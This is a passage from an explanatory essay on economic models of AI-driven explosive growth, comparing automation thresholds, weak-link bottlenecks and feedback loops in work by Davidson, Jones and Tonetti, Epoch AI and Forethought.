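| Software research and production | 2 | 50% |
| Software research | 1 | 100% |
| General research | 0.53 | never |

Automating one more percentage point of chip research moves the economy five times as far toward the threshold as automating a point of software research or production, and more than nine times as far as a point of general research. Fully automating software research only just reaches the threshold by itself, and a little automation anywhere else would then make growth explosive.

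These percentages are shares of tasks, weighted by importance, that AI does instead of people, not shares of workers who use AI. A chip designer who asks a chatbot for advice all day has automated only the tasks she no longer does herself.

The 13% threshold depends heavily on the estimate for chips, which accounts for two-thirds of the 7.53. If the returns to chip research were 2.5 instead of 5, the threshold for equal automation would rise to 20%, and the threshold for automating chip research alone would rise to 40%. Halving the returns to software research would raise the equal-automation threshold only to 14%, but it would rule out an explosion from software alone.

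Davidson and colleagues concede that 13% may look surprisingly low and note that it depends on the Cobb-Douglas assumption, which the next section drops.

### Why growth responds late and then steeply

Below the threshold, automation raises the long-run growth rate without making growth explode. To see by how much, suppose that AI does a share f of the work everywhere, and that the number of people in production and in each kind of research grows at the same steady rate. Solving for balanced growth shows that automation multiplies the long-run growth rate of output by

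(1 − f) / (1 − 7.53f)

The numerator falls a little because human labour, whose growth drives the system, now has a smaller weight. The denominator, 1 minus the loop gain, shrinks to zero at the threshold.

| Share of work done by AI in every part | Long-run growth, as a multiple of growth without automation |
|---|---|
| 0% | 1 |
| 4% | 1.4 |
| 8% | 2.3 |
| 10% | 3.6 |
| 12% | 9.1 |
| 13% | 41 |

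The first four percentage points of automation raise the growth rate by 40%, while the increase from 12% to 13% more than quadruples it. The growth rate doubles at about 7% automation in this simplified version and at 8% in Davidson and colleagues' own calculation. By then, the economy has more than half the automation needed for explosive growth.

Actual growth would rise even more slowly at first, because an economy takes time to approach its long-run growth rate. At 8% automation, growth might take decades to double. Economic statistics would therefore give little warning that the threshold was near, and measurements of the automated shares would be more informative.

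### From a threshold to a date

Even after automation crosses the threshold, a singularity can be decades or centuries away. In a model with only the chip loop, where the number of human researchers and the chip budget are constant, λ = 1 and β = 0.2, the growth rate of chip quality H is proportional to H^(f_H − 0.2). If chips improve by 37% a year at the start, the singularity arrives after 1/[0.37 × (f_H − 0.2)] years. That is 270 years if AI does 21% of chip research (f_H = 0.21), 54 years at 25%, 27 at 30%, and 9 at 50%. Davidson and colleagues likewise say that an explosion in the whole economy may take many decades if it starts close to the threshold.

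Davidson and colleagues ran a simple simulation, calibrated to recent trends in AI progress, to estimate dates for the whole economy. In it, the automated shares jump once, at the start, and then stay constant.

| Scenario | Loop gain | Years until the singularity |
|---|---|---|
| AI does 15% of the work in every part | 1.13 | about 16 |
| AI does 20% of the work in every part | 1.51 | about 9 |
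| AI does all software research and 5% of everything else | 1.33 | about 6 |

(One sentence in the paper gives the first two dates the wrong way round. The note to its figure has them in this order.)

The dates are much earlier than in the examples of slowly growing fields because AI is already improving quickly. Davidson and colleagues cite an estimate that the world's stock of AI computing power has doubled every seven months since 2022. If that growth and the yearly tripling of algorithmic efficiency both fully translated into AI labour, AI labour would be growing about tenfold a year.

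The last scenario has a lower gain than the second but an earlier date, probably because the software loop runs so fast once AI does all the work in it. With λ and β both equal to 1, the number of new software ideas per year is proportional to AI labour, which is hardware times software. Dividing by the level of software gives its growth rate, which is therefore proportional to hardware alone. If hardware kept doubling every seven months, the growth rate of software would too, even before the other loops added anything.

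### How far to trust the dates

The simulation assumes very high investment, with 41% of output going into one of the model's two kinds of capital and 25% into the other, which leaves only a third for consumption. At the historical Western saving rate of about a fifth, the thresholds would be the same, but the stock of hardware would grow more slowly and the singularity would come later.

The simulation also assumes that human research effort keeps growing at its recent pace. At the 7.4% a year estimated for chips, effort would more than triple in 16 years, and it is unclear where the extra people would come from. Human researchers' contribution matters most in the scenarios where AI does only 15% or 20% of the research.

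Holding the automated shares constant could make the dates too late. An AI system able to do all software research would probably soon be able to do more than 5% of the work elsewhere, and each extra percentage point raises the gain. But assuming a sudden jump at the start could make the dates too early, since companies take time to reorganise work around a new tool.

Building time is a more serious problem for the six-year date. A chip factory takes 1.6 to 2.2 years to go from the start of construction to production, so six years allows only three or four rounds in which the output of one generation of factories helps pay for the next. Trammell adds that forecasts of timing are incomplete until the limit on parallel research is measured.

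The simulation therefore shows that a singularity within a decade is consistent with the estimated returns to research, given rapid automation and very heavy investment, but it is weak evidence about when one would happen. Weak links between tasks would make the dates even later.

### Letting investment respond

Davidson and colleagues fix the investment shares in advance, while in Epoch AI's *GATE* (2025), short for Growth and AI Transition Endogenous model, investment depends on the value of automation. An imaginary planner divides the world's output between consumption, ordinary capital and AI to make people as well off as possible over time. AI investment goes to chips or to research on chips and software. The planner then splits the computing power between training, which increases the share of tasks that AI can do, and running AI workers on those tasks. More AI workers produce more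 output, part of which is reinvested in AI.

This feedback loop is entirely economic. In the accompanying technical paper, *GATE* (2025), research effort is the amount of money spent on research. Better software therefore speeds up further software research only by raising output or by leading the planner to spend more. The model holds general technology constant, so its AI makes no discoveries outside computing.

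In the model, each chip costs more when chips are added faster. Suppose the parameter for how steeply costs rise is 3 and the timescale parameter is one year. Compared with adding chips very slowly, the cost per chip is then 2.3 times as high when yearly additions equal the existing stock, and about ten times as high when they are four times the stock. Chips also wear out or become obsolete at about 30% a year.

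In *AI and explosive growth redux*, Potlogea and Ho (2025) report that the planner's best choice is still to invest $25 trillion in AI in 2025, or 24% of world output. Workers worldwide earn around $50 trillion a year, and full automation would let AI do all of their work, so an investment this large pays for itself if it brings full automation forward by a few years.

With GATE's default settings, growth takes off well before AI can do every task. It exceeds 20% a year when AI can do 30% of tasks, and 30% a year when AI can do between about half and 70%. These figures aren't comparable with Davidson and colleagues' 13% threshold, which is the level of automation at which growth would eventually run away even if automation went no further. GATE's figures measure how fast output is growing at a given moment, and its default settings make tasks poor substitutes for one another.

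Potlogea and Ho do not believe the model's dates. Its default forecast for 2027 is growth of 23%, which they consider extremely unlikely. They therefore tried a run with three extra obstacles:

- Research spending is much less productive than in the default run, to imitate firms that invest too little because others share the benefits.
- Investors see a 50% chance that AI will never be able to do more than 30% of tasks.
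- People who lose a task to AI cannot move to another.

Growth was then 12% a year when AI could do 40% of tasks, close to the fastest growth that East Asian economies achieved in the 20th century. It still passed 30% around the point of full automation.

The model's most awkward result is the gap between the planner's AI investment and what the world actually spends. When Epoch AI released the model, it said that 10% of world GDP was about 50 times what the world was then spending on computing power, which implies actual spending of about 0.2%. Including both reduced returns to research and investor uncertainty lowers the planner's initial AI investment only from 24% of output to about 15%. Potlogea and Ho list other possible explanations, including expected regulation or taxes, the unknown cost of robots and conformism among investors, but they can't identify the main one. They take the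 gap as some evidence that the world invests too little in AI. It could equally mean that investors know something the model leaves out, as they acknowledge.

After full automation, growth in GATE levels off at a high rate because the model then behaves like the AK economy with constant general technology. The technical paper explains that letting AI improve general technology would often have produced a singularity, and that the planner's problem is hard to solve when future consumption is infinite. The steady growth is therefore partly a result of Epoch AI leaving out AI's effect on general technology to keep the model solvable.

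### What ends an explosion

GATE also includes physical limits on the efficiency of chips and software. For each, the speed of progress is proportional to the number of doublings left before the limit. If the best possible chip were a million times as efficient as today's, research would progress at half its normal speed once chips were a thousand times as efficient, because half the doublings would remain. For some standard algorithms, computer scientists have already proved that no method can be faster by more than a constant factor.

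Heat also limits computing power, because all the energy that computers use ends up as heat, and the Earth can shed only so much of it without warming. The technical paper caps usable computing power at 2 × 10^38 operations a year, which is what chips of the present kind could do at their best theoretical efficiency with 1% of the solar energy that reaches the Earth. The cap equals the output of nearly seven quadrillion Nvidia H100s, the leading chip for AI training when the paper appeared. An accelerating economy would still reach it quickly. A world with the equivalent of 20 million H100s would need about 28 doublings, or some 16 years at one doubling every seven months.

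Other limits may come earlier. The GATE paper cites an estimate that the time needed to move data between chips could severely limit training runs beyond 10^28 to 10^31 operations, however many chips a company owns. Ord adds that even the best possible neural network may perform far worse than some other method using the same computing power, and that AI may lack data on skills that are hard to put into words.

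Some singularities don't need an outside limit to stop them. If a system stopped making mistakes at some kind of task, the average time between its failures would become infinite, while its success rate would reach 100%. Ord notes that METR's measure of the longest tasks AI can complete could similarly go to infinity without AI getting any better at abilities the test doesn't cover, such as creativity.

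Ord thinks a limit on speed is particularly likely, separate from any limit on how capable AI can become. Speed depends on the generation time, the time one trip around the feedback loop takes. This ranges from decades for a successor to the machines that print today's most advanced chips, to months for a better way to train models, to seconds for changes to the software around a model. The fastest loops improve only a small part of the system, so on their own they soon stop producing gains. The slower loops include steps that Ord doubts can be shortened indefinitely.

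If each generation improves AI by a constant percentage, Ord expects an explosion to go through several phases. Progress is exponential while people do the research. As AI takes over the research, generations get shorter and the growth rate rises, so growth is superexponential. Once generations are as short as they can get, growth becomes exponential again, but at a faster rate than when people did the research. Finally, progress levels off as AI approaches whichever limit comes first.

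If each doubling in Solomonoff's example takes at least one month, growth is superexponential for only the first five doublings. If the ceiling were a trillion times the starting speed, the other 35 doublings would take one month each, or about three years in total.

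## Can tasks that resist automation stop the acceleration?

The thresholds in the previous section are based on the Cobb-Douglas assumption that tasks can substitute for one another, so enough AI labour can always make up for a shortage of people. Many tasks can't be substituted this way. A hospital whose AI reads a million scans an hour still needs someone to operate on the patients. Aghion and colleagues argue that growth may depend less on what people are good at than on "what is essential and yet hard to improve". The idea goes back to the economist William Baumol, who observed that when some industries become much more productive, the industries that lag behind take up a growing share of spending.

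### Output when every task is essential

The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how easily more of one task makes up for less of another. For two equally important tasks with outputs X₁ and X₂, total output is

Y = [½ · X₁^((σ−1)/σ) + ½ · X₂^((σ−1)/σ)]^(σ/(σ−1))

As σ approaches 1, this becomes the Cobb-Douglas form, here the square root of X₁ · X₂. Suppose a clinic needs scans read and patients treated, and starts with one unit of each. AI then reads more and more scans while the staff treat the same number of patients:

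| Scans read | Output, σ = 0.3 | Output, σ = 0.5 | Output, σ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 1.25 | 1.33 | 1.41 |
| 10 | 1.34 | 1.82 | 3.16 |
| 100 | 1.35 | 1.98 | 10 |
| Unlimited | 1.35 | 2 | Unlimited |

When σ is below 1, the slow task limits output no matter how good AI gets at the fast one. Economists call such a task a weak link or a bottleneck.

The clinic can still gain by moving its scan readers to treating patients. In general, if L people who are equally good at every task concentrate on a share h of the tasks, and machines do unlimited amounts of the rest, output reaches a ceiling of

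L · h^(−1/(1−σ))

The table shows this ceiling as a multiple of what the same people would produce if they did every task themselves.

| Share of tasks left to people | Ceiling, σ = 0.3 | Ceiling, σ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2.7 | 4 |
| 20% | 10 | 25 |
| 10% | 27 | 100 |
| 1% | 720 | 10,000 |

The ceiling can be very high, but it is finite as long as people do any essential task, so no loop can reach a singularity with a fixed set of automated tasks. The explosion condition from the previous section still gives the loop gain at any moment if each f is AI's share of the cost of the work. That share shrinks as AI labour becomes abundant. In the clinic with σ at 0.5, scan reading accounts for 50% of the cost at first, 9% once AI reads ten times as many scans, and 1% at a hundred times. If AI did half of the tasks in all four parts of the economy, the loop gain would start at about 3.8 and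 fall to 0.7 by the time AI did ten times as much as people on each task, so growth would speed up and then slow down.

### What infinitely good machines would add

Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I*, calculate what happens if machines become infinitely productive at some tasks while everything else stays the same. If those tasks account for a share s of all costs, output rises by a factor of

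(1/(1−s))^(σ/(1−σ))

Software accounts for about 2% of US GDP, and cognitive work that someone could do remotely with a computer accounts for perhaps a third. The last row of the table applies the formula to everything that machines already did in 2023, when capital earned 42% of income.

| Tasks that become infinitely productive | Gain in output, σ = 0.3 | σ = 0.5 | σ = 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software (2% of costs) | 0.9% | 2% | 6% |
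| Cognitive labour (33%) | 19% | 50% | 238% |
| All existing machines (42%) | 26% | 72% | 413% |

Jones and Tonetti round the 19% down to 18%. Conversable Economist's *Growth Effects of AI Modest for a Decade or Two at Least* (2026) reports a similar calculation from a recent essay by Charles Jones. In that calculation, AI replaces all cognitive labour, worth half of all inputs, and GDP rises by 19%. The formula gives that result if σ is 0.2.

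These figures are calculated as if the people who used to do the cognitive work stay idle. If they could do the remaining tasks as well as the people and machines now doing them, the gain at σ = 0.3 would be nearly 80% instead of 19%. That is still a one-time gain, and it is an upper limit because a displaced accountant, for example, can't immediately work as an electrician.

The choice of σ, the elasticity of substitution between tasks, matters a great deal. Jones and Tonetti use 0.3, the average elasticity between capital and labour in one review of many studies. More recent estimates of that elasticity run from 0.4 to 0.7. Jones and Tonetti argue that σ should be lower than these figures because firms also respond to prices by giving tasks to machines, which makes capital and labour look more substitutable than tasks are.

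Their other evidence is the income from computers. The number of transistors on a chip has grown about 50-million-fold since the 1970s. Yet the share of private business income that goes to information technology rose only from about 3.7% to 4.3% during the late 1990s, and has since fallen to 3%. If σ were above 1, this share would have risen as computers became cheaper, so its fall fits a σ below 1.

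### Automation since 1950

Jones and Tonetti then ask how much of past growth came from automation. In their model, either people or machines can do each task, and firms use whichever is cheaper. For example, farmers first tilled the soil by hand, later used an ox and plough, and now use satellite-guided tractors.

A firm switches to a machine at the moment when the machine and the worker cost the same, so the switch itself adds nothing to productivity. The gain comes afterwards, because the task now improves as fast as machines do. This gives a simple equation for the growth of total factor productivity:

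productivity growth = baseline + capital share × machines' lead

The baseline is the rate at which people get better at their tasks, plus the rate of any improvement that affects all tasks. The lead is how much faster machines improve than people do.

Productivity in US private business grew about 1.2% a year from 1950 to 2023. To find the baseline, Jones and Tonetti take the growth of labour's contribution, 2.3% a year, and subtract the part that came from automation concentrating workers on fewer tasks. The ceiling formula puts that part at 1.7%/(1−0.3), or 2.4%, which leaves a baseline of −0.1%. Since capital's share averaged 0.35, machines must have improved about 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people to produce the observed growth. Strictly, −0.1% is an upper limit and 3.6 points is a lower limit, and both rest on the assumption that firms tend to automate the tasks that use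 the most labour.

If firms had automated no further tasks after 1950, at least 87% of the productivity growth since then would not have happened, even if existing machines had improved just as fast. Capital's share of income, which rose to 42%, would instead have fallen almost to zero as those machines became cheap.

The calculation requires an estimate of how many tasks machines did in each decade, but no statistical agency collects that data. Jones and Tonetti asked ChatGPT's Deep Research tool to list, for each industry, 100 to 150 essential tasks that people could in principle do, and to estimate how far firms had automated each one by a given year. The simple averages for private business are 33% in 1950, 55% in 1975, 72% in 2000 and 81% in 2023.

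The conclusions depend heavily on these answers. If the true pace of automation was half what ChatGPT reported, the lower limit on machines' lead falls from 3.6 points to 0.1, and the baseline could account for 1.1 of the 1.2 points of productivity growth. In an earlier version of the paper, Jones and Tonetti called the ChatGPT estimates the key "weak link" in their results. They plan to repeat the exercise many times to measure the error, but this would show only how consistent the estimates are, not whether they are accurate.

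### Two simulated futures

For the future, Jones and Tonetti let part of output pay for research, and research improve machines quickly and people slowly. Better machines take over more tasks in both production and research, which raises output and pays for more research. The loop gain is

r × [θ_L + θ_K · s/(1−s)]

Here r is the returns to research, set at 1/3, close to the estimate for the whole US economy. θ_L and θ_K are the percentages by which people and machines improve at their tasks when the stock of ideas grows by 1%, and s is capital's long-run share of income, about 0.36. In both simulations θ_L is 0.5. In one, machines improve as they have in private business since 1950, so θ_K is 4.13. In the other, machines everywhere improve as they did in the US computer industry between 1987 and 2017, so θ_K is 9.96.

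| | Past automation continues | Every industry resembles computers |
|---|---|---|
| Machines' yearly lead over people | 3.6 points | 9.5 points |
| Share of remaining human tasks automated per year, at the start | 1.7% | about 4% |
| Loop gain | 0.95 | 2.06 |
| Growth of income per person, at the start | 2% | 4.2% |
| What follows | 2.5% growth by 2075 | nearly 10% growth by 2040, infinite income before 2060 |

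With a gain of 0.95, growth eventually settles at 19% a year, but takes far longer than a century to get there. Income per person in 2060 is only 13% above what steady 2% growth would give. With a gain of 2.06, the one-variable feedback equation would reach infinity in about 22 years. The full simulation takes nearly 40, and Jones and Tonetti attribute the difference to weak links. Because that simulation starts in 2020 with growth already at twice the historical rate, it is better evidence of how long such an explosion would take than of when it would happen.

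Jones and Tonetti's examples of tasks that might stay human for decades include caring for a confused patient with dementia through the night and rewiring a renovated building. Nobody knows whether machines will ever do the last few tasks, so they run each simulation three ways. If machines eventually do everything, growth explodes in both simulations. If the human share of tasks shrinks towards zero without reaching it, the loop gain determines the outcome. If people always do 3% of tasks, growth rises for a time and then falls towards 0.5% a year, the assumed rate at which people get better at their work. If past automation continues, the three paths are almost identical for the next 75 years, so even with perfect growth data we could not tell which path the economy was on.

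Even if people do only 3% of tasks, those tasks limit output. With σ at 0.3, the ceiling on output is about 150 times what people could produce without machines, compared with about 11 times when people do the 19% of tasks that ChatGPT classified as human in 2023. Income could therefore still rise more than tenfold before human tasks stopped its growth.

These results are preliminary and have already been revised. In January 2026 the slower simulation had a gain above 1 and put income 19% above trend by 2060. By March the gain was 0.95 and income was 13% above trend. Charles Jones's May slides, *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (2026), put growth in the faster simulation at 13% by 2040, up from nearly 10%, while growth in the slower one rises by only about a tenth of a percentage point. Bayesian Investor's July blog post *Weak Links and Limits to Economic Growth* (2026), which responds to a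 talk by Jones, gives the same 13% but puts σ at 0.2 instead of 0.3. The revisions matter much less for the next few decades than for the distant future, because only a gain above 1 leads to a singularity.

### How fast automation has to move

Davidson and colleagues accept that tasks may be poor substitutes, but reply that their explosion condition still holds if automation keeps pace with the growth of AI labour. Their condition needs AI's share of costs to stay constant. Let u be the number of tasks that people still do, divided by the number that AI does. Spreading AI labour N evenly over its tasks, and human labour L over the rest, gives

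human cost / AI cost = u^(1/σ) · (N/L)^((1−σ)/σ)

As AI labour becomes more plentiful, the second factor rises and AI's share of costs falls. To cancel this, u has to fall in proportion to (N/L)^(−(1−σ)). If σ is 0.3 and AI labour doubles every year relative to human labour, u must fall by about 38% a year, because 2^(−0.7) is about 0.62. If people started with half of all tasks, they would do 8% of them after five years and less than 1% after ten. With σ at 0.5, the required fall is 29% a year. If AI labour grew tenfold a year, as some trends in the previous section imply, the required fall at σ = 0.3 would be 80% a year.

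Past automation was much slower. By Jones and Tonetti's figures, u fell roughly 3% a year, from about 2 in 1950 to 0.23 in 2023. That was enough to keep capital's share from shrinking because machines were also improving slowly.

AI research might be an exception. Tadepalli's task model of AI research has the same weak-link structure. Tadepalli objects that in the standard model, enough first-year computer science students could replace Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models. To rule this out, the task model makes research tasks complements, with an elasticity of substitution (σ) of 0.61, and lets AI's share of them approach 100% without reaching it.

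An explosion is still possible in this model because the ceiling set by human tasks rises as their share of research work shrinks. For an explosion to happen, the ceiling has to more than double each time research effort doubles. Given how fast AI companies have added staff, the human share would have to shrink by about 28% a year, or 45% if σ is 0.3.

METR measures the longest tasks AI can complete. In its data, each doubling of that length lets AI do about 60% of the work it previously couldn't. Counting only the part of the trend that comes from better software, Tadepalli estimates that the human share shrinks by about 69% a year, which would raise the ceiling fast enough. But the estimate comes from 96 tasks, and it assumes that the longest tasks in real research are distributed like the longest in the test. Tadepalli also calculates that knowing σ exactly would remove only 2% of the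 uncertainty about an explosion.

Two models give reasons why automation might keep pace. In Jones and Tonetti's middle case, better machines make it profitable to automate more tasks, which keeps capital's share of income roughly constant. Farboodi and colleagues find that in their data-driven economy, automation outpaces the bottleneck effect whenever σ is below 1/η, where η measures how much machines learn from extra data. If η is 0.5, this holds for every σ below 2. When tasks are hard to substitute, firms have to run all of them in proportion, so data accumulate evenly and machines improve on the next task to be automated as fast as on the others. The result assumes that machines can learn any task from data, which people who believe in permanent weak links doubt.

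### Why 81% and 13% do not contradict each other

Machines did 81% of tasks in 2023 by ChatGPT's count, and growth did not explode. That figure can't be compared directly with the 13% threshold for explosive growth given by Davidson and colleagues, because the two percentages measure different things.

Jones and Tonetti count every machine since before 1950, including combine harvesters and welding robots. Davidson and colleagues treat such machines as ordinary capital, and their f covers only the work that AI takes over from people. More importantly, f is AI's share of the cost of that work, and the number of tasks that machines do is a poor guide to cost. Between 1950 and 2023 the share of tasks that machines did rose from 33% to 81%, but capital's share of income rose only from 35% to 42%.

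Whether the economy has reached the threshold therefore depends on how much firms spend on AI to do work compared with what they spend on people. Finding that AI did 13% of the tasks in every part of the economy would not be enough to show that it had. In production, spending on AI was still relatively small in the data Jones and Tonetti use. If all information technology earns 3% of income and the labour share is 0.6, AI can account for at most 5% of production work. The share in chip design or software research may be much higher, but no one publishes it.

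### Could innovation seek out the weak links?

Growth in Jones and Tonetti's simulations is slow partly because the model leaves out research aimed at particular tasks. Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, points out that all research in the model goes into one stock of ideas, which improves machines at every task in fixed proportions. Real firms would aim their research at the bottlenecks because, as Charles Jones notes in his slides, weak links are the source of scarcity and therefore earn high returns. If people did the last 5% of tasks in an otherwise automated economy, they would receive most of the income, and a robot that could replace them would be enormously profitable.

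Coey also notes that the model has no separate loop in which AI improves itself, no digital workers whose numbers can grow through investment, and no machines that make people better at tasks they continue to do. AI might also change r by helping scientists find and combine earlier work. Coey concedes that listing such extensions is easier than modeling them. They would not all help equally, since a faster software loop would do little for an economy whose remaining bottlenecks are nursing and electrical work, whereas research aimed at those jobs could remove the limit.

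Bayesian Investor expects growth of at least 30% by 2040, mostly because the author thinks general-purpose robots will match people at physical work around 2030, whereas Jones's slower simulation implies the 2040s or later. The author also says that σ stops mattering once people are no longer the weak links. That is correct if machines can do everything, since doubling the machines then doubles output whatever σ is. The author cites METR's trend and recent results in robot dexterity, but neither shows that a robot can replace an electrician at a competitive price.

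The blog also argues that industrial expansion does not need the tasks that are hardest to automate, such as dementia care or professional sport. Similarly, Rebelo's "core" of capital goods can grow forever if it needs no input in fixed supply. Machines might produce more machines at an accelerating rate while care improved slowly. Consumers would then have vastly more goods but not much more care. If they valued both and could not substitute one for the other, measured living standards would grow far more slowly than the machine sector.

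### Bottlenecks inside research

Weak links can also slow the production of ideas. Charles Jones observes that computers invert matrices very quickly, but people still decide which matrix to invert. In *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development*, Benjamin Jones (2025) works out what this means for a laboratory that divides a fixed budget between machines and people to make progress as fast as possible. The machines, from microscopes to AI, can do a share of the research tasks.

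A small improvement in machines then speeds up research, at first, by the size of the improvement multiplied by machines' share of the research budget. If a laboratory spends 4% of its budget on machines, a 10% improvement in all of them speeds up its research by about 0.4%. This share changes as machines improve. Suppose that machines can do half of the tasks, σ is 0.5, and machines initially cost the same as people for the same work. Machines take half of the budget. Their share falls to 24% when they cost a tenth as much, and to 9% when they cost a hundredth as much. Each further improvement helps less, and research can never go more than four times as fast as at the start.

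That limit is the ceiling from the table above, applied to research. If AI could do 90% of tasks, the limit would be 100-fold, so extending AI to new tasks is worth more than perfecting it at tasks it already does. How much AI can speed up research will differ by field. A team designing a cancer drug can use AI to predict a protein's structure, but it still has to test the drug in cells, animals and people.

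In AI research, the essential input may be computing power for experiments, because better software increases the supply of researchers without adding chips. Tadepalli reports that estimates by Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu (2025) of the elasticity of substitution between research labour and research computing range from zero, where neither can replace the other, to values at which they are substitutes.

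Suppose a company divides its research budget equally between labour and computing, and AI then makes research labour a thousand times as plentiful on the same chips. Research effort would not rise at all if the elasticity of substitution between the two were 0. It would double at 0.5, rise 32-fold at 1 and rise about 270-fold at 2. A software explosion on fixed hardware is therefore impossible at the low end of the range, while computing would not hold it back at the high end. Existing data do not settle which end is right.

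A shortage of computing power differs from a shortage of people, though, because output can be spent on more chips. A computing shortage would move the feedback from the software loop to the chip loop, which has higher returns to research but depends on factories that take time to build.

### Land and other fixed factors

Conversable Economist notes that even unlimited AI would not create more land or natural resources. In the Cobb-Douglas case this hardly affects the threshold, because chip and software research supply most of the loop gain and neither uses land in the model. If land has an exponent of 0.1 in production and labour's exponent falls from 0.6 to 0.5, fully automating production alone gives a loop gain of 0.83 instead of 1. The total gain for the four parts of the economy falls from 7.53 to 7.37, and the threshold for equal automation rises from 13.3% to 13.6%. Davidson and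 colleagues likewise report an increase from 13% to 14%.

The result changes if land is a weak link. Jones and Tonetti's formula for infinitely productive tasks can be applied to everything except land. If land accounts for 10% of costs and σ is 0.5, unlimited amounts of everything else would raise output at most tenfold. At σ = 0.3, the limit would be 2.7 times today's output. An economy growing by 30% a year would reach the tenfold limit in less than nine years.

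## Which loop would matter more in practice?

The explosion condition adds up the gains from every loop, so an economy could cross the threshold mainly through research or mainly through production. Economists and AI forecasters disagree about which is more likely. The route affects how much warning people would get. Machines that took over ordinary jobs would change wages and output for years, while faster research inside a few AI companies might go almost unnoticed.

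### Research or ordinary work

Trammell and Korinek consider automated production a surer route to fast growth than automated research. They calculate that if r is a third, roughly the estimate for the whole US economy, automating research alone would raise the long-run growth rate of technology from a third of the population growth rate to half of it. With the population growing by 1% a year, technology would improve by 0.5% a year instead of 0.33%.

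The transition could still be dramatic. Trammell and Korinek estimate that, with AI software as capable and efficient as the human brain, the world's stock of Nvidia chips in early 2026 could run about 10 million virtual researchers, roughly the number of human researchers today. That capacity has been doubling every ten months. During the transition, AI researchers might also work out how to automate production, which would make the acceleration last. Trammell and Korinek also describe how research could depend on production. If AI researchers need information that only a working economy generates, even millions of them would have to wait for output to grow.

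Epoch AI's *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D* makes the stronger claim that automating ordinary work will contribute more than automating research at every stage. US labour productivity grew by about 1.9% a year from 1988 to 2022, and the essay attributes only about 0.4 points of that to research. About half of the growth came from giving workers more capital, and much of the rest came from sources such as better management and learning on the job. The United States also spends about 20 times as much on labour in general as on research labour, so most of the paid work for an AI that could do any job would be outside research.

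These averages describe research as a whole. In the four-part model, automating production matters more than automating most kinds of research, which is consistent with Epoch AI's view. But chip research has far more weight in the model than production does. Chip research is a small part of the economy, so its past contribution to GDP is a poor guide to what it could do once better chips supply more researchers.

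For AI research, Epoch AI's main argument is that researchers need experiments. Computing power for experiments and the efficiency of AI software have grown at similar rates, which suggests that one depends on the other. Epoch AI uses an elasticity of substitution of 0.7, estimated for labour and capital in US manufacturing, and concludes that a software explosion on a fixed stock of chips would end before software became ten times as efficient. With that elasticity, and a budget split equally between researchers and computing, even unlimited researchers could raise research effort only about fivefold. But Epoch AI knows of no good estimate for AI research, and the manufacturing estimate is a weak proxy.

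### Which jobs AI would take over first

Epoch AI also expects AI to take over many ordinary jobs before it can replace scientists. For example, it judged that only six of 14 tasks medical scientists do require abstract reasoning alone. The same was true of only one of the five most important tasks, which include handling toxic materials and preparing tissue samples. An AI that could do the whole job would need to coordinate with colleagues, manage long projects and do manual work, so it could do most other jobs too.

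Trammell and Korinek cite a study that found scientists and researchers were the most exposed to language models among 11 groups of occupations. This is compatible with the earlier finding, despite the apparent contradiction, because a model can speed up much of a scientist's work without being able to run the laboratory.

The software loop, though, depends on AI researchers, who do nearly all their work on computers. The jump in the amount of code that Anthropic's engineers merge, mentioned earlier, suggests that this work is changing sooner than most. Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026) found in *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy* that most US firms used AI lightly or not at all, and that its effects on employment were small and mixed. Epoch AI predicted the opposite order, although writing code faster is still some way from automating research.

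### Three loops with different delays

Forethought's *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (2025) divides the feedback into three loops. In the software loop, AI improves the methods for training and running AI. In the chip technology loop, AI designs better chips for existing factories to make. In the chip production loop, AI and robots build more factories and more chips. The table gives Forethought's rough estimates for each loop once AI does all the work in it.

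| Loop | Main delay | Chance that the loop alone makes progress accelerate | Possible improvement before physical limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software | Training a new model, about 3 months | 50% | About a trillionfold |
| Chip technology | Adapting factories and making new chips, many months | 65% | About a millionfold |
| Chip production | Building factories, years | 80% | About 100,000-fold with energy captured on Earth |

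Forethought puts the chance of acceleration at about 75% for software and chip technology together and at 90% for all three loops. These figures leave out human obstacles such as regulation and war, so the overall chances are lower.

The slowest loop is the most likely to sustain itself because it depends least on new ideas. As in the AK model, doubling the robots doubles what they can build, so any improvement they make to their own design is enough for acceleration. Scarce raw materials could weaken this loop, but Forethought notes that innovation has more than made up for scarcity in the past. For software, Forethought's central estimate is that doubling the thinking that goes into research produces 1.2 doublings of progress, with a range from 0.4 to 3.6. Progress accelerates only if that figure is above one, so the data hardly favour either outcome.

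Forethought expects the software loop to start first. AI companies can record their own researchers at work and train models on the data, whereas chip engineers work for other companies and often learn through apprenticeship. Even if AI took over both kinds of research on the same day, software would advance faster. An AI company could train eight generations of models, at three months each, in the roughly two years it takes to build a chip factory.

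The loop that starts first won't necessarily contribute the most. In one of Forethought's scenarios, software quickly improves about a thousandfold, then its progress slows and the chip loops take over at a gentler pace. In another, software and chip technology never accelerate by themselves, and progress speeds up only as robots build more factories. Software has the most room to improve in the table, at twelve factors of ten, but about seven of those lie beyond the efficiency of the human brain, and Forethought's estimate for that part is very uncertain.

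Software and chip technology are technological loops, while chip production is an economic loop within a single supply chain. Like Rebelo's core of capital goods, chip production could grow while the rest of the economy stayed much the same. Epoch AI doubts that the supply chain can be so separate, because chip factories buy from many other industries, and AI would probably have to spread through those too. If so, Forethought's chip production loop would look much like Epoch AI's broad automation, and the main disagreement is about how far software can advance before then.

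### Does AI already pay for its own chips?

Part of the economic loop is already running, since AI companies spend some of their revenue on computing power. The research firm Capital Economics estimates that the largest builders of data centres, such as Amazon and Microsoft, will double their spending to around $800 billion in 2026 and raise it to $1 trillion in 2027 (CBS News, *Data centers are unpopular — and a powerful motor of economic growth*).

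AI revenue covers only part of this spending. According to IBTimes UK's *Economists Warn of Permanent AI Layoffs and Weigh Donald Trump's Stimulus Options*, the economist Jared Bernstein put the industry's revenue at just under $300 billion and its capital spending since 2024 at more than $1 trillion. If the revenue figure is for a year, it equals less than two-fifths of what the largest builders are spending in 2026. The rest comes from investors, lenders and the profits of older businesses. Bernstein worried that some of the financing is circular, as when a chip maker invests in a company that uses the money to buy its chips.

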